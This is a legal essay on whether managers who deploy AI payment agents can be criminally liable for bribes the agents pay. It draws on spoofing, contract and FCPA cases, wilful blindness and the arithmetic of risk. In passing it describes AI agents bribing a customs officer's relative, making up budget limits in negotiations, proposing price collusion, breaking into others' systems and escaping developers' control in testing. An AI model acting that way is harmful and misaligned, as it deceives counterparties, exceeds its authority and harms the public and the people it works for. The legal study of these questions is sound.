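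This seems to closely match the missing-mind problem. A company that lets software make its payments has set things up so that no one is thinking about a bribe when it is paid, and it seems wrong for its staff to benefit from that.

The American legal scholar Paul Robinson analysed cases of this type in a 1985 article, *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*. The usual approach was to deny a defence to anyone who was to blame for needing it. Robinson considered this too crude, because it can convict a careless person of an intentional crime. He proposed allowing the defence for the later conduct and basing guilt on the earlier conduct and the person's attitude at that time towards the eventual crime. On this approach, a man who drinks to get up the nerve to stab a rival can be guilty of murder. If he drinks knowing that alcohol makes him violent, he has been reckless about the stabbing.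 If he had no reason to expect trouble, he is not guilty of the stabbing.

Robinson's method separates intending an earlier act from intending the harm that follows, which a prosecutor might conflate. A man can get drunk deliberately without intending to hit anyone. Similarly, delegating payments to an agent is nearly always deliberate, with a budget and a signature, and it deliberately removes human judgment from each payment. But a manager intended bribery only if he delegated so that the agent would pay bribes.

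Even the stricter rules about drunkenness do not treat getting drunk as a substitute for intent. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), the House of Lords held that drunkenness is no defence to crimes such as assault, for which recklessness is enough. It still allowed drunk defendants to deny the specific intent that more serious crimes require. Bribery is like those crimes because a briber must intend something beyond the payment, such as influencing an official. So if a court treated reckless delegation like reckless drinking, the prosecutor would have proved only recklessness, which is not enough for any of the main bribery offences.

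### Coscia's decoy orders

In two later cases, software made trades that nobody was watching, and judges had to decide whose state of mind counted. One is the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). Coscia was the first trader convicted under the federal ban on spoofing, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) called the decision the first federal appellate guidance on the ban.

Coscia commissioned two trading programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round of copper trading, his software placed a small order to sell five contracts at slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy, at rising prices, to make demand appear to be growing. When the price rose and the small order sold, the software did the same in reverse, with large orders to sell, and bought five contracts back more cheaply. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The software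 repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made Coscia $1.4 million.

In a spoofing case, the prosecutor has to prove that the trader already meant to cancel the order when he placed it. The cancellations alone proved little, since high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, as Coscia's lawyers pointed out. But his programs were written to cancel the large orders when one began to fill, when the small order had filled completely, or after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds. The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The trading record fitted this description, as 35.61% of his small orders on the Chicago exchange filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones.

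The Seventh Circuit upheld Coscia's conviction, for which he had received a three-year prison sentence. It held that a jury could easily infer from this evidence that he had meant to cancel the large orders from the outset.

Coscia cannot have been thinking about each of the 450,000 orders as it went out. The judges nevertheless referred to his intent "at the time he placed his orders", although his programs placed them. This makes sense because he had decided in advance what would happen to every large order, and he still stood by that decision while the programs ran. A standing intention can evidently cover many automatic acts, so the number of payments the importer's agent makes, 5,000 a year, is not in itself an obstacle to finding intent.

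### Boonen's fallback price

The other case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). It is a civil contract dispute, so it does not settle anything about guilt, but the judges explicitly addressed the problem of timing.

B2C2 was a trading firm that used a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written software that set prices by reference to other orders on the exchange. He gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when there were too few orders. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine left few orders on the exchange. Quoine's system then forced two customers to buy ether at whatever price was available, and thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

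Quoine argued that its customers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side actually knew of it, or ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades until they were over, so the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the software made the contracts. They asked whether he had set the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he had acted to exploit the mistake. They found that he had done neither, and Quoine lost on this issue. Boonen's main reasons had been to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened, and he could not have known of the customers' mistake without foreseeing a "perfect storm".

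Two academic critics objected that a programmer cannot know of a mistake that nobody has made yet. The majority answered that the programmer need not foresee the details, because what matters in law is the type of mistake. In a bribery case, this would mean that a manager who had payments to customs officers in mind need not have foreseen this officer or his brother. The judges also took into account anything the programmer, or whoever runs the software, learns before the contract is made. That would matter for a manager who keeps an agent running after a warning.

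Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought it artificial to judge the trades by what Boonen had believed when he wrote the program. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. That was easy to answer, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's test is attractive for undoing a contract but poor for convicting anyone, because it would attribute to defendants a thought they would have had if they had been watching. It might even help the importer's manager, because if he would have stopped the $900 payment on seeing it, that is evidence that he never intended it.

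### Agents that choose their own means

In both cases the judges could infer a person's state of mind from the program, because the software did what somebody had designed it to do. The Singapore Court of Appeal called B2C2's software deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output and that the program cannot develop its own responses. The judges could therefore work backwards from the trades to Boonen's state of mind. The Seventh Circuit called Coscia's algorithms "pre-programmed", and his three cancellation rules come close to a written statement of what he intended.

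AI agents built on machine learning may respond differently to the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singapore rules about mistake, contrasts such systems with programs in which every step traces back to a programmer's decision. In *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, Asil and Wollmann report that when they asked ChatGPT how to set prices in 2023, the same question occasionally produced a different answer.

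The more important half of the Singapore definition is the part about software developing its own responses. When an agent does that, its output may no longer result from anyone's decision about that kind of conduct. Variable output matters less. A program that picks one of ten customs officers at random and sends him $900 is not deterministic, but whoever wrote it intended every bribe. An AI agent with all randomness switched off might behave identically in identical circumstances and still pay a bribe that nobody had contemplated. Mance quoted the trial judge's prediction that the law would develop further where a computer could "be said to have a mind of its own".

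Such independence does little to excuse a manager who wants officers bribed and leaves the details to the agent, because he has still chosen the kind of act. His instructions to the agent, or to the people who configured it, would be evidence against him, as Coscia's instructions to Park were.

The position is different if the manager wanted only lower duties. The poisoner, the smuggler, Ceballos and Coscia had all decided on the harmful act before it left their control, and the later event carried out that decision. The doctrines can carry the manager's state of mind forward from March to September, but it is still only a wish for lower duties.

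A prosecutor could reply that whoever wants an end also wants the means to it. That is a fair inference if the manager knew there was only one means. For example, if he believed that no importer at that port got the lower heading without a bribe, then telling the agent to get it was telling the agent to pay one. But there are normally many lawful ways to cut import costs, and a manager who asks for savings can honestly expect the agent to use them. Cases where the manager suspected that the agent might pay bribes are harder, and depend on how certain he was and which offence prosecutors charge.

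It is also somewhat unclear whose mind to examine. The Singapore judges looked to the programmer, who was also a director of the firm that used the program. The nearest equivalent for the importer's agent is the developer, whose engineers trained a general-purpose model and may never have heard of the importer. Coscia's position is closer to a deployer's, because he told a designer what he wanted his programs to do and then used them. In a large company, however, one person may write the agent's objective, a second may connect the agent to the bank account and a third may read the test results. To convict an individual, the prosecutor generally has to prove that the same person had the guilty mind and helped to cause the payment, and the person who read the test results may have had no say in the launch.

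### Intent in the agent's own conduct

If no person intended the bribe, one approach is to look for the intent in the agent, as Asil and Wollmann do for price-fixing. In their example, a manager lets a language model set prices. Perhaps without the manager's knowledge, the model emails a competitor's pricing manager and proposes that both companies raise prices, starting with a 20% increase by the competitor. The competitor agrees. Asil and Wollmann argue that the model has then made an agreement with criminal intent under the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels. Because the model has no money to pay a fine, they would hold its company liable through respondeat superior, the rule that makes a corporation answerable for what its employees do in the course of their work.

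Under this proposal, the importer would be guilty if the logs show that its agent paid the consultancy to get the goods reclassified, because the agent would then have intended a bribe. The prosecutor would not need to prove anything about the deployment decision. The proposal's main advantage is that it covers the case that every doctrine about earlier human fault has to leave out.

Asil and Wollmann's argument has a problem with respondeat superior. They cite a 1909 Supreme Court decision that upheld the conviction of a railway company whose managers had granted illegal rebates. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) cite the same decision but draw nearly the opposite lesson, that corporate guilt still requires a culpable human whose intent the law can attribute to the company. Mukherjee and Chang's reading seems better, because the 1909 case allowed courts to attribute a manager's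 guilt to his employer and did not concern a company in which nobody was guilty.

The argument also suits price-fixing better than bribery. Asil and Wollmann rely on *United States v. U.S. Gypsum Co.*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1978 that knowing the probable effects of anticompetitive conduct can be enough for criminal intent. When they asked ChatGPT for a single profit-maximising strategy, it proposed a "Collusive Pricing Strategy" and accurately explained how collusion keeps prices high. A court might accept that explanation as something like knowledge of probable effects. American bribery law requires the payer to act corruptly, which an accurate explanation of how bribery works would not show.

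The proposal would not help convict the importer's manager in any event. Asil and Wollmann list the two companies and the competitor's pricing manager, who knowingly agreed, as those who could be criminally liable, but not the manager who handed pricing over to the model. In the customs case, the equivalent defendants would be the importer and the officer, if he knowingly took part.

Mukherjee and Chang reject legal personhood for AI and propose a "permeable legal fiction" that would let courts trace an AI system's behaviour to the human choices that shaped it. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for a standard of care. It would then map the connections between developers, deployers, users and AI systems in a causal graph to divide the blame among them. In one of their examples,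 a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material the user never asked for.

This would help with part of a bribery case. An agent's recorded plan to get goods reclassified by paying the officer's brother would help show that the $900 was not an ordinary fee. A missing check on payees would lead investigators to whoever decided to omit it.

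The proxy for intent is less convincing. The importer's agent pursued two goals: lower costs, which the manager gave it, and a favour from the officer, which it adopted on its own as a means. If a court treats the second goal as the manager's, it convicts him of an intention he did not have. If it uses the agent's plan only as a clue to what he knew, the conviction depends on his own knowledge, and the proxy adds nothing to the ordinary rules of evidence. The proxy for a standard of care does not solve this, because falling below such a standard is negligence. None of Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies, which range from a self-driving car collision to an algorithmic cartel, concerns bribery. A prosecutor could use the agent's logs to prove that the $900 was meant to buy a favour, but convicting the manager would also require evidence of what he himself thought, such as a plan in those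 logs that he had read before he approved the launch.

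## Knowing at deployment that a bribe will be paid

A manager who told his agent to cut costs may be sure that it will pay some bribes even if he doesn't want it to. Perhaps he expects one in 1,000 of its 5,000 payments to be a bribe, and launches the agent because the rest will save the importer a lot of money. In ordinary speech, he knew that the agent would bribe someone. Whether he knew it in the legal sense is less clear, and depends on whether a future bribe counts as a fact or a prediction and whether a prosecutor may add up the risks of the separate payments.

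### High probability and substantial certainty

Knowledge matters most under the FCPA's clause on intermediaries. Until 1988 the clause covered payers who knew that money would reach an official and those who had "reason to know" it, a standard close to negligence. Congress then deleted "reason to know" and defined "knowing." The definition for public companies is in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, and the provision for other American businesses uses the same definition.

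Under this definition, a person knows of a circumstance if he is aware or firmly believes that it exists. He knows of a result if he is aware or firmly believes that it is "substantially certain to occur". The definition's next sentence adds that a person knows of a circumstance if he is aware of "a high probability" that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. No similar sentence lowers the standard for results.

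The Model Penal Code makes the same distinction. Its high-probability rule applies only to "the existence of a particular fact". According to the official commentary, the drafters deliberately excluded the results of a defendant's own conduct because these are always in the future when he acts.

A federal rule on semiconductor subsidies, eCFR's *§ 231.106 Knowingly*, goes further than the FCPA by covering awareness of a high probability of something's "existence or future occurrence". Because the FCPA lacks the words "future occurrence", a manager launching an agent counts as knowing that a bribe will be paid only if he is nearly sure of it. If the FCPA included those words, it would be enough that he thought the bribe highly probable.

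When the manager deploys the agent, a bribe looks like a future result of that decision, because the agent has not yet chosen the consultancy and the officer's brother may not have founded it. If the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent will pay at least one bribe in its first year, the risk is serious but falls short of substantial certainty, so he does not know that a bribe will follow.

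In September, the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the consultancy already has an arrangement to pass half its fees to the officer. This arrangement either exists or it doesn't, so the lower standard applies. If a jury regards 70% as a high probability and the manager lets the agent keep paying the consultancy, he does so "knowing" where the money will go, as the clause requires, even though he is no more confident than he was at launch.

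This difficulty probably arises less often with human intermediaries, because a corrupt broker has usually planned the bribe or agreed on it with the official before taking the client's money. That plan or agreement is an existing circumstance, even though the bribe has not yet been paid.

A prosecutor could try the same approach with software, but it would go too far. The argument would be that on launch day the importer's agent either has a tendency to bribe customs officers or does not, so a manager who thinks it probably does is aware of a high probability of an existing circumstance. But the clause requires knowledge that money *will be* given to an official, and a tendency may never lead to a payment. Almost any prediction can also be restated as a claim about the present. For example, a driver who fears his brakes will fail also fears they are worn. If such a restatement were enough,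 the higher standard for results would hardly ever apply.

### Wilful blindness

The high-probability rule comes from a doctrine that judges developed for people who deliberately avoid learning the facts. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A* (2011), a civil patent dispute. SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. He found none, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to an American company.

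SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test but still ruled for SEB, by eight votes to one, because Pentalpha had been wilfully blind. A wilfully blind defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it, so recklessness is not enough. Pentalpha had copied SEB's fryer without telling the lawyer it hired to check for patent infringement, and the majority could think of no reason for withholding this except to be able to deny knowledge later.

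Criminal courts have since adopted this formula. An opinion on FindLaw quotes a trial judge who instructed the jury on both requirements in a prosecution over counterfeit goods.

Anthony Kennedy, the one dissenter, objected that "Willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as guilty as those who know, since they may have good reasons for not asking, as when a defence lawyer prefers not to learn whether his client's testimony is true. Kennedy's first objection has little force under the FCPA, because Congress wrote the high-probability rule into the Act, but it has more under section 201, which contains no such rule.

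The best-known FCPA case on the subject is the prosecution of Frederic Bourke, a founder of the accessories company Dooney & Bourke. In 1998 he invested in businessman Viktor Kozeny's plan to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company when the government privatised it. *Fortune* had called Kozeny the "Pirate of Prague". According to Pooler (2011) in *USA v. Bourke*, Kozeny had agreed to pay officials, including the president, an "entry fee" of $8 million to $12 million. He also promised officials two-thirds of the vouchers he had bought for the auction, so that they would share the profits without investing anything.

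Prosecutors mainly argued that Bourke knew all this, relying on testimony from Kozeny's lawyer that he had told Bourke during a walk in Baku. They argued alternatively that Bourke had avoided finding out. He knew that corruption was pervasive in Azerbaijan and was aware of Kozeny's nickname. He had also helped set up separate American companies to shield investors from liability, and sat on those companies' boards instead of the main company's.

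In a recorded call with his lawyers in May 1999, Bourke asked what an investor should do if somebody at dinner mentioned having paid off an official. One of his lawyers testified to warning him that he could not look the other way if he thought there might be bribes. Kozeny had given up on the privatisation by the end of 1998, so the call came after the payments. Pooler still considered the call the strongest evidence that Bourke had avoided learning the truth. A message the importer's manager sends in October could likewise be evidence of what he was avoiding learning in March.

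The trial judge read the jury the FCPA's definition of knowledge, then added that jurors could find knowledge if Bourke was aware of a high probability of a fact and "consciously and intentionally avoided confirming" it so that he could deny knowing it. They could not find knowledge if he had merely been negligent or had actually believed that the deal was legal. In *United States of America against Viktor Kozeny and Frederic Bourke, Jr*, which considered his motion against the verdict, Scheindlin (2009) recorded that the jury had convicted him of conspiring to violate the FCPA and of making false statements. The appeals court upheld both convictions.

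The added words matter because the FCPA's text does not require a defendant to have avoided learning the truth. A manager may strongly suspect that the consultancy shares its fees with the officer and not care, without ever avoiding the evidence. His awareness of a high probability satisfies the Act's definition of knowledge, but he has not been wilfully blind. A prosecutor could ask for a jury instruction that follows the Act's words alone, but a cautious prosecutor would also look for evidence of avoidance, since the only instruction that *Bourke* approved included it.

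*Bourke* is much less useful against a manager on launch day, because a scheme already existed when Bourke invested, while the manager does not yet have one to avoid asking about. He may still avoid learning how the agent behaves by choosing not to test it. Wilful blindness fits better once the agent is running. If the manager sees the consultancy's name in a payee report, guesses who owns it and tells his staff to stop sending him the reports, he has done roughly what Pentalpha did with its lawyer.

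Prosecutors in *Bourke* also used evidence about other people who had investigated the investment. A lawyer for another potential investor had spoken to Kozeny's lawyer, read press reports about Kozeny, and advised his client that the investment was "dumb" and might raise an FCPA problem. Pooler allowed this testimony because Bourke had access to the same sources. Evidence that an importer's rival had examined the same agent and refused to give it payment authority might be admissible for the same reason, but only if the importer's manager could have learned what the rival knew.

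### The arithmetic of 5,000 payments

A manager can also become nearly certain of a future bribe just by having the agent make enough payments. If each payment independently has probability *p* of being a bribe, the chance of at least one bribe in *n* payments is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the importer's 5,000 payments a year.

| Share of payments that are bribes | Chance that a given payment is a bribe | Average number of bribes a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
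|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

If 1 in 1,000 of the agent's payments is a bribe, a manager who knows the rate and can do the arithmetic is practically certain that the agent will bribe someone during the year. He can also be 99.9% sure that any particular payment, including the $900 payment, is honest. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, he can reasonably expect a year without bribes.

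But the year is an arbitrary period. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of a bribe is about 2% on the first day, 34% in the first month and 71% in the first quarter. If the importer requires monthly renewal of the agent's authority, the manager never approves a period in which a bribe is more likely than not. It would be odd if he could avoid knowledge by approving each month separately instead of the whole year at once.

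Running more agents has a similar effect. A company that runs ten such agents, each with a rate of 1 in 10,000, faces the same 99.3% chance as the importer with one agent at 1 in 1,000. The company would know that a bribe was coming even though each of its agents had a tenth of the importer's rate.

The formula also assumes that the payments are independent, which is doubtful for software. The same model handles every payment under the same instructions, so an agent whose first bribe succeeds may keep paying them. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the importer's agent is disposed to make one payment in 50 a bribe, and that otherwise it never bribes anyone. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of any bribe during the year is only about 5%. A prosecutor who relied on the 99.3% figure would need to show that the bribes occurred more or less at random, and that the manager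 believed they did.

A manager can know that a bribe will be paid without using the formula. If he has watched the agent for years and says that it "does this every few months", he is sure enough that it will do so again in the next year. But a jury should not assume that he made a calculation from a figure he never saw.

The FCPA's intermediary clause gives some support for adding up the payments, because it covers a payer who knows that "all or a portion of such money" will reach an official. A prosecutor could argue that the manager authorised a year's payments together and knew that a portion of the total would go to officials. This argument would work well against a client who gave a corrupt human broker a budget for the year, because the broker is one person receiving one sum. But the AI agent is not a recipient, and the money goes to thousands of separate payees, so "such money" more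 naturally means what each payee received. The consultancy received $900, which the manager thought was 99.9% likely to be an honest fee.

### Knowledge of some bribe and knowledge of this one

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguished knowing that an act will harm a particular person (individualised knowledge) from knowing that an activity will very probably harm somebody (statistical knowledge). In his main example, the owner of a construction company is sure from experience that a large project will seriously injure some workers, even with reasonable precautions. The law doesn't normally treat the owner as having knowingly injured them, but it would if the owner ordered work to continue knowing that it would crush a particular worker.

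Simons gave a qualified defence of this difference. If the risk to each worker is acceptable, the owner does not become a knowing wrongdoer by building more houses. Otherwise, a firm that built a hundred houses would be guilty, while a hundred firms that each built one just as carefully would not. The importer's arithmetic leads to the same strange result, because it would treat one company running ten agents differently from ten companies running one each.

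A company that sells a million cars a year can be virtually certain that people will die in some of them, and its engineers may be able to estimate how many. Nobody thinks its directors knowingly kill those people. This is partly because each buyer takes a small risk in return for the use of a car, and partly because society accepts the total risk. The intuition weakens if the company knows of a cheap repair that would prevent many of the deaths and decides against it. That decision makes the company more blameworthy, but the directors still don't know who will die.

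The usual objection is that nobody should escape blame just because he cannot yet name the victim. The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz similarly argued in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that if we know a policy will harm someone, we should give that person's complaint its full weight even though we cannot identify the person in advance. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) takes the other side, defending the view that a policy should be judged by each person's chance of harm beforehand. On Reibetanz's view, the importer's manager should answer for the five bribes he expects, while on Frick's, it matters more how small a risk he took with each payment.

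These arguments do not fully apply to bribery. Construction workers accept some danger in return for wages, but citizens have not accepted a small chance of corruption at customs in return for cheaper imports. Bribery also has no victims to identify in the usual sense, and a briber need not know which officer will take his money.

As a compromise, the commentary to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the civil law of injuries, recommends treating near-certainty of harm as intent only when the harm will fall on a particular victim or on someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. That would exclude the carmaker, whose possible victims include everyone on the road. But it might count against the manager, because an importer that uses one port may deal with a dozen customs officers, a small class in one place.

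Even so, treating this kind of near-certainty as knowledge of a bribe would cover too many cases. The chief executive of a company with 100,000 employees can be practically certain that one of them will bribe somebody this year, however good the training is. If that were knowledge, running a large company would come close to being a crime. Employees make their own guilty choices, whereas the importer's agent is a tool that the manager switched on. That is a good reason to hold him more responsible for the agent's payments than a chief executive is for an employee's crimes, but it doesn't make him any better informed about the $900.

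A manager who expects about five bribes among 5,000 payments probably does not count as knowing, for that reason alone, that the payment to the consultancy is one of them. He would know if he could pick out the bribes by type. If he is sure that the agent bribes someone whenever an officer queries a tariff heading, and sees that an officer has just queried one, he is close to knowing of a particular bribe. A manager who knows only the overall rate has taken a risk with each payment, which is a matter for the law of recklessness.

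### From knowledge to purpose

Proof of knowledge would not be enough, because the prosecutor must also show a corrupt purpose. Similarly, *Punishment and Blame*, a paper on the levels of criminal fault, notes that attempt, accomplice liability and treason often require purpose. The paper also discusses whether lawyers overstate the value of such distinctions.

In *Bourke*, the jury had to find more than conscious avoidance. Pooler upheld the instructions because they required the jury to find that Bourke knew of the conspiracy's object and intended to help achieve it. That object had to be corrupt and wilful bribery. Bourke's intention was easy to infer because his investment would pay off only if officials approved the privatisation, and he showed that he wanted the bribery to succeed when he asked one of Kozeny's employees, "Has Viktor given them enough money?"

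Courts often infer purpose from knowledge, since defendants rarely state their aims. Gervais and Nay note that criminal courts ordinarily infer intent from circumstances and sometimes impute it. They also cite a closer analogy in contract law, where statutes recognise contracts that software makes without human review. The decision to deploy the software supplies the intention the contract needs.

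This works for contracts because they require only a general intention. A company that sets up software to buy things intends to be bound by what it buys. Bribery requires a more specific purpose, which a general decision to use payment software does not supply.

Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1940s help show when knowledge is enough to infer intent. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), suppliers sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. The Court held that even suppliers who knew what their goods were for had not joined the distillers' conspiracy by selling them. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), however, the Court held that a jury could infer that a mail-order drug company intended to help a small-town doctor sell drugs illegally. The company had sold him far more morphine than any ordinary practice could use, encouraged bulk orders with discounts,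 and continued after official warnings. It also had a stake in the illegal trade, because it would have sold far less without that trade.

The importer's manager looks more like the sugar sellers if 4,995 honest payments produce nearly all the savings. He doesn't need the five bribes, which cost money and could put him in prison, so he tolerates them as a side effect and would be glad if they never happened. The inference that he intended the bribes becomes much stronger if he knows that they produce most of the savings, because without them the agent would hardly be worth running. Either way, the jury decides whether to draw that inference. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people to intend the ordinary consequences of their acts.

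English law might allow a jury to find intention from knowledge. In *R v Woollin* (1999), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may find intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated this. If the same approach applies to "intends" in the Bribery Act, a manager who knew that the agent was virtually certain to influence an officer could be guilty without wanting it to. But a court might read the word more narrowly for bribery than for murder, because the bribery offence depends on what the payer hopes to get from an official. The prosecutor would also have to explain why a 99.3% chance of at least one bribe made this particular bribe virtually certain.

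The inference from knowledge to purpose is weaker still for a prosecutor relying on wilful blindness, who must ask the jury to treat strong suspicion as knowledge and then that knowledge as purpose. Someone who avoids finding out about bribes may want them to continue undisturbed, as prosecutors said of Bourke, or may only dread the trouble an investigation would cause. Even clear proof of knowledge can help the defence dispute purpose. If the manager wrote at launch, "Expect about five bribes a year; find a way to block them", the note would show that he expected bribes, but it would also be his best evidence that he did not want them.

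## Recklessness at deployment and the offences it can support

Few deployers will have worked out that their agent pays five bribes a year. More often, a manager will suspect that the agent might bribe someone, have no idea how likely that is, and launch it because the savings look good. If the risk was serious and he had no good reason to take it, he was reckless.

Recklessness is well suited to judging decisions made months before the harm. Under the Model Penal Code, a person must be nearly certain of a future result to know it will happen, but recklessness covers a risk that something "exists or will result" from the person's conduct. A prosecutor therefore need not prove whether the customs officer and his brother had an arrangement by the time the manager launched the agent in March or only made one in August. The prosecutor will find it harder to identify an offence for which recklessness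 is enough.

### Gervais and Nay's two experiments

Gervais and Nay argue that criminal law should look at the decision to deploy instead of the moment of harm. In their view, releasing a powerful system into a high-risk field without adequate safeguards may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the exact harm. People would then answer for their own choices, and the law would not have to treat software as capable of guilt.

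Their article reports two experiments that bear on what a deployer can be expected to know. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the test environment kept causing failures, such as missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, the agent rarely repeated a command that had failed. It tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and never replaced its objective with an easier one. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure were present, apparently because small fixes were useless and it had to start again with a new design.

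In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep costs low, stay flexible and obtain the source code. The seller's agent had instructions to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or any advice on tactics. Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents also misled each other, although nothing in their instructions suggested it, by making up budget ceilings and claiming cost constraints that their objectives did not contain.

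Gervais and Nay call this misrepresentation consistent, but they don't report how many of the 100 sessions included it. They also count high opening demands as misrepresentation, which most negotiators would consider ordinary haggling. They conclude that a deployer who lets such agents negotiate can less easily plead ignorance of this behaviour.

The experiments provide less evidence about bribery. The obstacles in the first were technical, and an agent's changing programming language when a tool fails does not show that it would break the law when customs refuses a request. The agents that gave up acknowledged what was stopping them. In the second experiment, the agents deceived the opposing party, but neither had the chance to pay a third person to betray an employer. Evaluations that give an agent that chance are better evidence for a prosecutor.

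### Awareness of the risk

A person is reckless only if they are actually aware of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), an English case, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the boys had not seen the risk, however obvious it would have been to an adult.

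Under the Code, the manager must also be aware of the risk of a particular element of the offence, which here would be a payment made to influence an official. Gervais and Nay say that developers, and often deployers, know that AI systems may behave unpredictably. Nearly everyone who has used one knows that, but it is too general for a bribery case. A manager who thinks "it might do something stupid" could be thinking of duplicate invoices. If he has noticed that the agent bluffs suppliers, he knows that it can be dishonest, and a jury might infer that he also thought of bribery. If he has joked to a colleague that it will be buying the customs men lunch, a jury could infer this much more easily.

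A published experiment shows only that the manager could have known of a risk. Unless he read or heard about the experiment, he was at most negligent. Gervais and Nay nevertheless expect that as evidence about agents accumulates, courts will treat more deployments in high-risk fields as reckless and keep negligence for dangers that nobody has yet documented. They also suggest that failure to stress-test an agent may support an inference that the manager was aware of the risk. It may do so if he considered a test and decided he would rather not see the result, but many managers will not have thought of testing.

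The hacking incidents of 2026 have prompted a similar argument about developers. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), thinks only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems can claim not to have known that they might. He argues that a repetition after a second, third or fourth incident is at a minimum "knowing". "Reckless" seems more accurate, because earlier incidents show that another is possible but don't make it practically certain.

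A company's own record is stronger evidence than news about its competitors. In November, California brought a civil suit against OpenAI. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that it might happen again. The importer's manager would be in a similar position if he had learned that the agent had already paid one officer's relative. Merely reading about OpenAI would not put him in that position, because breaking into a server and bribing an officer are different kinds of misconduct.

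### Substantial and unjustifiable risks

The Code gives no percentage for a "substantial" risk. The Supreme Court of Colorado interpreted the word in *People v. Hall* (2000), in which a ski lift operator and former racer skied too fast down a slope at Vail and killed another skier. A lower court had thrown out a charge of reckless manslaughter because his skiing was not more likely than not to cause a death. The Supreme Court reinstated the charge, holding that even a fairly small chance can be substantial if the possible harm is grave, and that a jury could infer from Hall's training that he knew the danger. The jury at his trial convicted him only of criminally negligent homicide. Even though he was an expert skier, it was harder to convince a jury that he had consciously ignored the risk than to show that he should have seen it.

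Under Hall's case, how likely a harm must be to count as a substantial risk depends on how serious it is, which helps a careless deployer. A 5% chance of killing someone is plainly substantial, but a jury might reasonably find that a 5% chance of one $900 bribe in a year is not. If the expected number were five bribes a year, the jury would probably find the risk substantial. Adding up the risks from a year's payments is less artificial for recklessness than it was for knowledge, because the manager created them all by a single decision and need not know which payment will be the bribe.

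A substantial risk can still be justified. The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that is likely to be fatal when the patient has no safer option. Here, the risk to be justified is that of running the agent without a particular safeguard, so it is not enough for the importer to say that the agent lawfully saves a great deal of money. Suppose the agent pays 200 new suppliers a year, and a clerk needs ten minutes to look up who owns each one. Checking them all would take about 33 hours. If those checks would have revealed the officer's brother as an owner, the manager took the risk to save less than one working week. He would have a stronger justification if the only effective safeguard were a lawyer's review of all 5,000 payments.

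### Gross deviation

Finally, the Code requires a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding person in the same situation. This protects managers who made a poor but understandable choice. It also lets the defence argue that companies have not used payment agents for long enough to settle on normal precautions.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because companies have long experience with people who handle money. Many do not allow one clerk to choose a supplier, approve its invoice and send the payment. A manager who drops that rule when he replaces the clerk with software needs a reason. The US Justice Department also publishes a list of questions for prosecutors to use when assessing corporate compliance programmes, and it added AI to the list in September 2024. The questions include how a company monitors its AI systems and what human decision-making it uses as a baseline for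 assessing them. Falling short of the list is not a crime, but a jury could consider the list when deciding what a careful company would have done.

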